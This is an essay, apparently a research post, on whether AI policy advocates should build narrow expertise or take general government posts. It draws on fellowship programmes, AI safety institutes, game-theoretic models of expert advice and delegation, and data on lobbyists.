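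Kalil often relied on specialists. He told Wiblin and Harris that his success as a generalist "depends on there being this very broad ecosystem of specialists". His team included a bioengineer with a doctorate from MIT, who handled biotechnology. When Wiblin and Harris asked whether more people should become generalists or specialists, he had no view.

Companies supplied expertise too. In the 1990s, export controls covered supercomputers above a performance level that Congress had set and the president could change. As ordinary machines got faster, Apple warned the White House that its products would soon count as supercomputers. The computing thresholds in Biden's 2023 order on AI would have become outdated in a similar way. Apple was right, but it also wanted to sell its computers. A generalist who hears about a rule mainly from the companies it restricts may struggle to tell when they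 are exaggerating.

It is harder to say how much Kalil himself achieved. Most of the evidence is his own account, and people interview him because things went well. He says he was lucky. In *A key power of the president is to coordinate the execution*, an online discussion of how the top of government works, a sceptic suspects that Kalil mostly produced press releases and points out that he had practically no direct power, so he had to coordinate even health agencies as an outsider. Kalil agrees that he lacked direct power but thinks this helped him, because an official with a budget and a department would have looked odd offering opinions on everyone else's work, whereas he could take up almost anything. The charge about press releases seems too harsh. One law he worked on lets every agency offer prizes of up to $50 million for solving a problem, and by 2019 agencies had used that authority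 more than 800 times.

Nanotechnology is the best evidence of Kalil's counterfactual influence, because he remembers no interest group or superior asking him to work on it. But it is a limited guide for advocates working on AI, because few people lose money when the government funds nanotechnology research. Kalil thought that a critical mass of AI researchers, with a champion inside government, could make a significant difference to funding for AI safety research, because the issue was technical, fairly cheap and in little conflict with other values. Limits on chip exports or frontier models don't meet those conditions. His record is therefore more encouraging for someone who wants a research programme than for someone who wants a licensing regime.

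Outsiders can also use many of Kalil's methods. Jennifer Erickson, who had worked on organ transplants in his team, continued that work after leaving government with Greg Segal, the founder of a nonprofit. They challenged the monopoly contract for running the US transplant network, using data suggesting that more than 28,000 usable organs a year went unrecovered. They put kidneys first because dialysis takes up about one per cent of the federal budget. Congress later passed a law that opened the contract to several organisations, though Renaissance Philanthropy gives the two only part of the credit. Erickson presumably used what she had learned in the White House, which suggests that some of the value of a government job outlasts the job.

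She and Kalil both had detailed knowledge of how government works, which may itself be a speciality. Grama and Thomas, in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, describe getting things done in government as a specialist skill, and agree with senior British officials that the old idea of the generalist civil servant is no longer useful. Blackburn, in *White House Policy Wonks*, wants White House policy jobs to go to people who understand how to make government work, not to campaign operatives or people with an outsider's mentality. On this view, the 2023 post and the critic both recommended expertise, but differed on whether it should be in one subject or in the government processes that handle all of them.

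### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours has given advice that supports each side. In February 2026, its *Many AI policy careers won't matter* told readers: "Focus on career capital rather than specialisation." Career capital means skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that are useful in later jobs. Most entry-level policy jobs will not focus on AI, but they let people build a network, watch policymaking up close, produce work they can show, and work with policy tools such as export controls. 80,000 Hours thinks a congressional internship may do more for a career than an AI job without those benefits, even though the intern will spend much of the time answering phones.

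In its career review from the same year, 80,000 Hours lists work in industry, technical research or another field relevant to AI among the useful kinds of experience. It writes that such work shows that an applicant understands the technology and "is often more valuable than a generic policy background." It also rates political and relationship skills as highly as subject knowledge.

The two pieces of advice are partly about different things. The February article is about what to look for in a first policy job, and the review is about what makes an applicant credible. Subject knowledge is also a form of career capital. The knowledge described in the review is a working understanding of AI and the debates about it, which is much broader than the law on industrial surveys.

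The two routes compete for time, because nobody can spend the same two years answering phones in Congress and working at an AI company. The February article recommends building expertise before a policy window opens, particularly in technical areas, where few experts may be involved. It also says that technical expertise matters more in federal agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs, which seems to be the most useful guide to the choice. Taking the general job first makes more sense for someone aiming for Congress than for someone aiming for the office that writes chip rules, who has more reason to learn about chips.

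80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important decisions to be made within three to five years move to AI-focused work earlier. It adds that people tend to overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

### What counts against the inside route

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because junior officials may wait years for any authority. So the commenters' advice to take almost any policy job needs qualifying, at least for people who want influence soon.

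Congress is quicker, and a strong performer there can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. Temporary appointments, including fellowships, can also get people in at a higher level. In her late twenties, Maya Shankar emailed Kalil and proposed an American version of a British government team that used research on human behaviour to improve public programmes. She arrived without a budget, recruited 20 behavioural scientists and got them to start 60 projects with agencies. Obama then signed an executive order that formally established the team. But Shankar was a Rhodes scholar finishing research at Stanford on the neuroscience of decisions, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had referred her to Kalil. Few applicants have such credentials and connections, and her case shows the value of specialist expertise as much as the value of working inside government.

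*A flaw in the influence policymakers to make an impact* argues that influence does not closely follow seniority, and that even when an advocate convinces a minister or official, that person can seldom produce a new law at that moment. If this is right, it is reassuring for junior staff, but it also makes senior posts less attractive.

One commenter passed on a warning from a senior policy official, who disliked the idea of taking any government job, climbing the ladder and waiting for the day to save the world. The official wanted people to learn all they could about their own corner of government and, ideally, tell others. *Why more EAs should work in government* argues for patience in a way that is compatible with this advice, since it values careful work inside the system to learn how institutions function and where someone could influence them. However, someone who follows the official's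 advice for several years will know one corner of government extremely well, which is close to what the 2023 post recommended, but on a government salary.

A harder problem is that staff work for someone else. *An Agent, Not a Mole*, an assessment of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the office in roles ranging from neutral broker to policy entrepreneur, "but always as an agent of the President". The wider the preference gap between an advocate and the decision-maker they advise, the less the advocate can do in such a job. Superiors and events also fill the working day, and nobody in Kalil's position could have declined to work on Ebola.

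Kalil's answer would probably be that superiors have no firm opinion on many subjects. Nobody had told him to work on asteroids that might hit the Earth, but he found that NASA was spending rather little on them, although the subject fitted its mission, and that its deputy head shared his interest. Aides had a lot of this freedom in technology policy when few politicians had views on it. They now have less of it in AI policy. In June 2026, an aide who favoured compulsory licences for frontier models worked for a president whose order expressly gave no authority for them. That aide could still have helped with voluntary testing, or tried to stop something worse, but could not have openly pursued compulsory licences.

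Many of the best posts are also partisan. Kalil named Robert Gates, defence secretary under presidents of both parties, as an exception among political appointees. Kalil himself spent the Bush years at a university. For many jobs, even a donation can tie someone to one party, according to 80,000 Hours. The American civil service avoids most of these partisan constraints, as do the British and EU systems, but 80,000 Hours thinks political appointees tend to have more impact because they set direction. An American advocate may therefore have to choose between having more influence some of the time and having less influence with fewer interruptions.

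Someone who expects to leave a government post can try to make the work last. Kalil wanted agencies' power to offer prizes written into law, because a new president could have cancelled an executive order. He also tried to convince career officials that a policy was worth having. Those who believed in nanotechnology continued the work after the people who started it had left.

The same durability makes mistakes more damaging. 80,000 Hours warns that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report. Even a well-meaning insider could tie AI safety to one political camp, give the false impression that officials have the risks under control, or suppress technology that would have done a lot of good.

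Turning down the job does not remove the risk, since somebody else will take it and may be less careful. Insiders can also prevent harm. *An Agent, Not a Mole* lists trying to kill bad ideas as one test of the science office's performance. For people unsure of their own proposals, Kalil suggested starting with measures they would be unlikely to regret, such as training more people who understand both AI and policy. That is sensible advice for a beginner, but it is less help to an official who has to decide by Friday whether to back a licensing rule, when waiting may also do harm.

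## Ways of combining expertise with a government post

An official who has to decide on a licensing rule can manage without much knowledge of AI if someone who has it can reach them before the decision. Advocates may therefore not have to choose between expertise and a government post. A broker can pass knowledge from experts to officials, one person can gain both expertise and a post over a career, or a government can bring experts in.

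### Brokers

One commenter on the 2023 post had mixed feelings about it and proposed go-betweens to connect policy specialists with the big-picture strategists the post had criticised. The go-betweens would need to learn new subjects quickly, respect the specialists, and understand what would help those specialists do their jobs and get promoted. The commenter thought a few years in government or a think tank would be good preparation, but that go-betweens who stayed longer might also absorb the field's groupthink.

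Those strategists mostly work outside government. Employers seem to worry more about the gap between technical people and officials. Several experts quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* rank the ability to act as a "bridge" between technical people and policymakers among the most valuable skills for that career. The guide describes most decision-makers as smart generalists who need someone to explain, for example, what a computing threshold means in practice.

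Such a person could have helped with the first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, which restricted chips above a certain level of performance. 80,000 Hours reports that within months Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers with the same underlying design as a restricted one, but with one specification changed just enough to escape the rule. An official who isn't a chip designer can foresee this, but somebody has to ask a designer which specifications a company could cheaply change, and get the answer into the rule before it is published.

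The best-known research on brokers comes from business. In 2004 the sociologist Ronald Burt published a study of managers at a large American electronics company. Those whose contacts spanned separate groups were more likely to have ideas that senior executives considered valuable. This fits the commenter's proposal, but abler managers may simply acquire wider contacts, and a result from a company may not apply to a legislature.

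A broker also depends on experts to share what they know and on an official to trust a summary that neither the official nor the broker can fully check. Kalil could check one scientist's claims with many others, but a newcomer has no such contacts. An aide who can already phone a good chip expert gains little from a broker.

### Doing one and then the other

People with technical training usually acquire the expertise first, as did the researchers who moved into the White House and helped to shape the chip controls. Remco Zwetsloot described an obstacle to this approach in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In 2019 he was helping to hire staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University. Many people he came across knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made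 hiring them risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and try to teach them the basics of AI.

That is evidence for taking a policy job first, at least where the basics are enough. Someone who designs tests of whether a model can help make a weapon would need to know more than the basics.

Some people start in general government work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's list *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes an official who has covered military capability at the Ministry of Defence and led work on AI regulation at the British government's technology department. The official now manages the UK AI Security Institute's relations with national security bodies. Knowing how the Ministry of Defence works is probably more useful in that job than being able to train a model.

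Brundage (2024), who had worked at the US Department of Energy, in universities and at OpenAI, encourages most people to get experience in several sectors. Companies know most about the newest technology and governments know most about which policies are feasible, so a person who moves between them brings knowledge the new employer lacks. He also advises people to read widely but to have a niche, a topic on which they were the first or the best.

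Brundage's advice counts against planning the sequence too closely. The exact job someone wants is unlikely to be open when they need it, and OpenAI did not exist when he started out. Spending five years preparing for one post is risky for an advocate, particularly in Washington, where a new president may reorganise the office. In 2024 he also had the impression that AI policy research had many junior applicants and too few senior people to supervise them. If that is still true, beginners will find it hard to become experts first, because few people have time to teach them.

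### How fellowships work

A fellowship removes most of the risk Zwetsloot described, because somebody else pays the newcomer's salary. He had found few programmes to send technical people to, and later started one, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the application and training for fellows who start work in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Competitive candidates can show knowledge of their technology, whether from a job, a degree or deep self-study, but they need no policy experience. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy.

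In April and May the fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. They then work full-time in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank for a year, with a possible second term. Junior fellows serve for six months and can go only to think tanks. The host directs all of a fellow's work.

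Horizon pays $130,000 a year to fellows, who typically have a doctorate or at least three years' experience, and $78,000 to junior fellows. A new senior grade, for people with about 12 years' experience, pays at least $190,000. In 2023 fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said then that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. That must be harder to avoid with the senior grade, which pays about as much as the top of the federal government's general pay scale.

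TechCongress places early- and mid-career technologists with members and committees of Congress for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older programme, which has sent scientists and engineers to Congress since 1973 and also places them in federal agencies. AAAS normally requires a doctorate, though engineers can qualify with a master's degree and three years' work. Its fellows serve for a year, and those in agencies can often renew. Scientific societies pay most of the congressional fellows, and agencies usually pay their own.

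The host office or committee largely determines whether fellows use their expertise. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, ten of the fifteen fellows in its 2026 group joined personal offices and five joined committees. One of the five works on export controls and semiconductors for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By contrast, a fellow in Representative Matt Van Epps's office covers issues including space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

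Specialists in other fields have had the same experience. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* describes a chemical engineer who joined Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office and helped with defence, energy and foreign policy. A fellow from the year before called this mix of subjects the most unexpected part of the job. Narrow expertise can therefore win someone a generalist post that leaves little time to use it. A fellow who wants to keep working on chips should probably seek a placement with a committee.

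A fellow who works full-time in a congressional office for free is also a legislative subsidy, except that the office decides how to use the fellow's time. As with other subsidies, the office may move its own staff to other issues, so the number of fellows in Congress overstates how much extra attention AI gets.

### What fellows do afterwards

Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of the 130 fellows the programme had placed by December 2025, or 27 per cent, had become congressional staff. These figures don't show which programme does better, because TechCongress' figure covers only jobs in Congress, while Horizon's covers any full-time policy or government role.

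Neither organisation compares its fellows with similar people who did not get a fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, doesn't either. Founders Pledge interviewed current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy when Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. Everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service, and the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to go into such work. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, but still called Horizon one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field.

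The missing comparison matters because Horizon selects for people who want a long career in public service. If 70 per cent of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in policy, the fellowship would have changed the careers of about 20 per cent of fellows, not 90 per cent. Horizon could find out fairly easily by asking those applicants where they work now, though their answers would not show whether the fellows changed any policy.

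Some of the praise for Horizon also comes from organisations with the same donor, so it is not independent evidence, even if it is sound. 80,000 Hours recommends Horizon's careers website and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving incubated and first funded Horizon's fellowship under the name Open Philanthropy, which it used until November 2025.

### The dispute over who pays

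Open Philanthropy's money made the fellowship controversial. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

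The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch. But many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics also feared that Open Philanthropy's interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain AI companies.

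The last charge fits the facts poorly, because Blumenthal had recently unveiled a plan to license AI that would have restrained AI companies considerably. The report established that the fellows had access to important offices, but not that any office would have written a different bill without a fellow.

A month later Zwetsloot replied to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but he said he ran the project independently and Horizon took no policy positions. He also said Horizon would refuse money from anyone who appeared to want specific policy outcomes. About fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of what they had seen there.

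This is a good answer to the suspicion that a donor tells fellows what to do, but a less complete answer to the question of how they became fellows. A donor does not need to give instructions if a programme mostly attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but people who share those concerns may still be more likely to apply.

The dispute returned in 2025 over chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow. That August he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The Senate included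 the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text.

The article also found Horizon fellows working on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. It also reported that Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replied that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum and that hosts direct the fellows' work. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

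In 2023, critics thought the fellows would spare technology companies from regulation. The more recent complaint was almost the opposite, since it concerned a bill that would have limited Nvidia's sales abroad. Both complaints were based on the fact that a donor with well-known views had paid for people to work in offices that were writing the rules. More transparency about the fellows' daily work would help with the question of influence, but the donor would still have paid for them to be there.

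In September 2026 senior officials attacked effective altruism, the donors' movement, by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the same campaign. The officials attacked the philosophy and its influence on AI companies rather than the fellowships, but they could easily turn next to an adviser whose salary came from the movement's largest donor.

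Congressional offices have kept accepting fellows despite the bad press. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. In July 2026 Horizon was still recruiting for the executive branch and listed the Department of War among its alumni's employers. But applications closed on 30 August, about two weeks before the officials' attacks, so the summer 2027 placements will be a much better test of whether agencies still want these fellows.

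A fellow's funding may also harm other people. An opponent of a chip bill can discredit it by pointing to a fellow who had nothing to do with the drafting, and a host may suffer politically for accepting help that made little difference. An advocate who can choose would do well to prefer a programme with many funders, or one funded by the agency itself.

### Specialist bodies

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves", because government needs this capacity permanently and in-house. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild the technical staff it once had. Its Office of Technology Assessment advised members on new technologies until 1995, when the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed it. Executive branches have meanwhile created expert bodies for AI.

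**The UK AI Security Institute** tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The British government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers, so it relies on companies to share their models. In 2025 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that it also has priority access to national supercomputers. The paper cites work the institute published in March 2026, which found that AI systems succeed at more hacking tasks when testers spend more on computing. A tester without that money would therefore underestimate what a model can do.

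The institute's clearest documented effect is on companies. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. OpenAI had little reason to invent the flaws, even though it had an interest in appearing cooperative.

**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It too tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. In a 2025 report, OpenAI credited the centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

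When the White House created a testing system for frontier models in June 2026, the power to decide which models it covers went to the National Security Agency rather than the centre, despite the centre's expertise. This is unsurprising for a classified test of cyberattacks, but it means that joining the centre would not have brought an advocate close to that decision.

**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Companies must notify it when they expect a model in training to cross the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Those that signed the EU's code of practice also send it their safety plans and a report on each model. The office can investigate, ask a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

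It has struggled to hire people who can use those powers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it employed 125 people in late 2025, against a target of 140. They were spread over six units, including one for "AI for Societal Good". Recruitment is slow, and pressure to balance nationalities has made it harder to fill posts, including leadership roles. Pay is a further problem:

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
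|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe, senior roles | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

Policy staff at the British institute, its closest equivalent to generalist officials, earn between $49,000 and $74,000. Its senior technical specialists earn more than twice as much. The EU office pays both groups on the same scale, so its policy jobs are competitive with the British ones but its technical jobs are not.

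Experts had a partial effect through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. Their text, published in July 2025, turned brief provisions of the AI Act into specific duties, such as a report on each model. By 2026, 24 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

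But the code often lets a company choose the safety measures it considers "appropriate", and lists safeguards for AI agents without requiring any of them. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that leading American companies had privileged access near the end and too much influence on the final text. Their source is an article that one of them co-wrote, so the two should be counted as one account. The experts also asked for 100 people in the unit that enforces the rules for these models and 200 for the Act as a whole, which is more than the entire office employed in late 2025.

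The British institute has computers and better-paid specialists but no legal powers. The EU office has too few specialists to use its legal powers fully, so an engineer might accept the lower salary in Brussels because one more specialist could make a larger difference there. The office would still have to get the engineer through its hiring process.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central government regulator can adapt fast enough. Ball, who later worked briefly on AI policy in the White House, points out that a threshold set for today's most advanced models will soon cover ordinary ones. Many thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. He proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers.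 Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Under that plan, most of the specialists would work outside government, where they are probably easier to recruit, judging by METR's salaries. However, certifiers would compete for business from the companies they inspect, and a lenient one might attract the most. Ball's safeguards against this include having government oversee the certifiers. Officials would then need enough expertise to recognise a lax inspection, which is hard if they have never carried out a good one.

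## Whether decision-makers follow knowledge or access

An official who cannot recognise a lax inspection has to rely on someone who can, and that person may want a different rule from the official. Economists have worked on this problem for more than forty years. Their models give a rough idea of how much an outside expert's knowledge is worth compared with having the power to decide but knowing less, a question that participants in the 2023 exchange left to intuition. Data on American lobbyists give some idea of whether outsiders get a hearing because of their knowledge or their contacts.

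### A model of biased advice

Much of this work builds on the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not and sends a message about it. Sending the message takes no money or effort, and the decision-maker cannot check it. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both.

In the simplest version, the unknown fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number is how strict a rule on AI chips the decision-maker would want if they knew everything the adviser knows about the chips. The adviser wants a rule that is stricter by a fixed preference gap, *b*. If the decision-maker would want 0.4 and the gap is 0.1, the adviser wants 0.5. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one they wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four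 times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

The adviser cannot simply report the number. If the decision-maker believed exact reports, the adviser would say 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. The decision-maker would expect this and subtract 0.1, the adviser would then exaggerate more, and soon the decision-maker would learn nothing from exact figures.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. With a gap of 0.1, the adviser can credibly say whether the number is below or above 0.3, but nothing more precise. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An adviser who knows that the truth is 0.2 wants a rule of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so has no reason to lie.

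Sobel and Crawford proved that advice in their model always takes this form, in which the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. With squared losses, the largest possible number of intervals, *N*, is the largest integer for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The adviser's expected loss is then:

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 + *b*²

The first two terms measure what the decision-maker still doesn't know after hearing the advice. The last is what the adviser loses because the decision-maker wants a different rule.

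Suppose the same advocate makes the decision but knows less about chips. They can aim for the rule they want, so they lose only through ignorance. If they know nothing, their expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, and removing half of their uncertainty halves that loss. The table shows how much uncertainty they have to remove to do as well as an outside expert who knows everything.

| Preference gap | Intervals the advice can convey | Outside expert's expected loss | Uncertainty the office-holder must remove |
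|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | about 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.041 | about 51% |
| 0.3 | 1, so the advice conveys nothing | 0.173 | none |

When the gap is small, an office-holder needs nearly as much expertise as the outsider to do as well. At a gap of 0.1, half the outsider's knowledge is enough. At 0.3, the advocate would do better to decide in complete ignorance than to advise with perfect knowledge. This is already true once the gap passes about 0.18, although advice still conveys some information at that point.

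The value of narrow expertise to an outsider depends heavily on how closely the decision-maker's aims match the advocate's. The theory of legislative subsidy also implies that experts should work with allies, but for a different reason: in that theory, allies need labour rather than persuasion. An expert whose senator shares their worries about AI loses little by staying outside government. An expert who wants compulsory licences under a president who opposes them would gain far more from a post with the power to decide, though that president is unlikely to appoint such an expert.

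In the model, both sides know how far apart their aims are. A real official has to guess, and may overestimate the difference when a donor with well-known views pays the adviser's salary. As a result, the official may give weight only to the adviser's vaguest statements, even when the two have very similar aims.

The figures are also the best case for the adviser. The model allows other outcomes for the same gap, including one in which the decision-maker ignores the adviser. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides do best on average with the most detailed advice possible, but they may not reach that outcome.

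### Where the model misleads

The model assumes that the decision-maker can't check anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an older approach, in which information is verifiable and an expert can withhold it but not lie about it. A decision-maker who knows that the expert has test results will usually take silence as bad news, so the expert often has to disclose them. A wide gap between the expert's preferences and the decision-maker's then does much less damage.

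Officials can check the sort of expertise the 2023 post recommended. A government lawyer can confirm in an afternoon whether a statute lets the Commerce Department demand reports from AI companies, but nobody can confirm in the same way how likely the next generation of models is to escape human control. An official who distrusts an advocate's judgement can still use a correct section number the advocate supplies, so knowledge of dull rules may help a distrusted outsider more than knowledge of AI risk.

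The model also overstates the influence of generalist posts, because few of them carry the authority to make decisions. A senator's aide advises the senator, and so has to persuade a decision-maker just as an outside expert does, but with less knowledge. Daily contact may make the senator more willing to believe the aide, but the model does not account for this.

Officials who make decisions usually answer to a superior, and those who must pursue that superior's aims lose as much from the preference gap as an outside expert does. At a gap of 0.1, such an official has to remove about 63 per cent of the uncertainty to match the expert, compared with 51 per cent for an official free to act on their own views. At a gap of 0.3, an official who knows nothing loses their advantage over the outside expert and does equally badly. The strong case for taking office when aims differ widely therefore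 depends on the freedom to act on one's own views, which an appointee in an opposing administration would rarely have.

Office-holders can also ask experts for help. If an office-holder and an expert want exactly the same thing, the expert has no reason to exaggerate and can share everything, so they lose nothing by dividing the knowledge and the office between them. An advocate who knows several sympathetic officials but no experts on chip rules should probably learn about chip rules, while one who knows many experts but no official they could advise has more reason to take the government job.

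### When an expert gets to decide

A decision-maker who doesn't know enough can hand the decision to an expert. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the decision-maker prefers this to taking the expert's advice as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the chip example, a minister who lets the expert decide gets a rule that is too strict by *b*. With a gap of 0.1, the minister's expected loss is 0.01, compared with 0.031 from deciding on vague advice. With a gap of 0.3, the expected loss from handing over the decision is 0.09, slightly more than the 0.083 from deciding in ignorance, so the minister keeps the decision. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Presumably experts who fear a veto shape their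 proposals to survive it and reveal less of what they know.

On this account, narrow expertise can itself lead to a position of power, provided the decision-maker trusts the expert's aims. The licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security is in roughly this situation. The officer decides on applications because more senior officials cannot study each one and can write rules that keep the officer's aims close to theirs.

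But ministers may not delegate even when Dessein's result implies that doing so would serve them. Statutes often name the person who must decide, and a minister who takes the blame for a bad rule may not want to let someone else write it. Hierarchy also complicates the theory. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior one. If the senior official leans the opposite way from the junior, the senior's filtering can make the junior's advice more informative. For some preference gaps, the minister then does better to keep the decision. Most ministries have such senior officials, so Dessein's argument for delegation is probably weaker there than in a two-person model.

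### What lobbyists' clients pay for

American law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients, issues and fees, so researchers know more about them than about most other advisers. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used these records to identify about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They wanted to know whether lobbyists mainly supply expertise or access to politicians.

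The study measured expertise by how concentrated a lobbyist's work was. Each disclosure form lists up to 76 issues, such as agriculture, defence or the budget. A specialist did at least a quarter of their work, by dollar value, on the same issue in every year they were active. A generalist never did more than a quarter of their work on any one issue. Each group made up about a quarter of all lobbyists.

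By that standard, a lobbyist who spends 30 per cent of their time on "defence" is a specialist. In the 2023 post, a specialist is someone who knows a particular office's reporting requirement, and the forms don't show who has that knowledge. A newcomer with only one or two clients may also count as a specialist by accident.

The researchers measured connections by whether a lobbyist had given money to a politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, too little to buy much, and they treated donations as a sign of an existing relationship. This measure misses many connections. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39 per cent had donated to their relative. Of 21 lobbyists and consultants the New York Times named as close to the Republican leader John Boehner, about half had donated to him. These errors probably make connections look less valuable than they are.

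Connections affected what lobbyists worked on. When a member of Congress moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that member were more likely to take up the committee's issues. The overlap in new issues was 17 to 77 per cent higher than average, depending on the method. There was no evidence that lobbyists followed politicians from a different party, and specialists followed their connections less than other lobbyists did.

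Expertise seems to have helped lobbyists reach politicians in the other party. About 17 per cent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. The difference was about 15 points for Democratic politicians and 5 for Republicans.

Bertrand and colleagues had expected this based on an extension of the advice model to two advisers. When the advisers lean in opposite directions, each limits how far the other can exaggerate, so the politician learns more from the pair than from either alone. An expert whose preferences are far from the politician's can therefore still be useful if someone else leans the other way. A senator who hears about chip controls from Nvidia might also want to hear from a specialist who favours tighter controls, even if the senator doesn't share that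 specialist's aims.

The evidence for this is indirect, because a donation does not show that the politician listened to the donor, or even met them. Specialists from the other party were also rare, at under 8 per cent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59 per cent.

### The price of expertise and of connections

Bertrand and colleagues then compared fees across more than 190,000 reports filed by outside lobbying firms, controlling for the issues, the year and the size of the team. A report cost 3 to 5 per cent more if the team included a specialist in one of its issues, and 8 to 10 per cent more if someone on the team had a connection to a politician who worked on one of those issues. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300.

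They also estimated how much individual lobbyists added to fees, from how fees changed when the same person worked in different teams. This estimate covered 3,926 lobbyists active for at least six years, which should exclude most newcomers who looked like specialists by accident. Specialists earned no premium, and lobbyists who concentrated on fewer issues seemed to bring in less. Lobbyists connected to at least five politicians brought in about 6 to 10 per cent more. The two results on specialists are compatible, because a specialist may command a higher fee on their own issue and an average or lower one on everything else.

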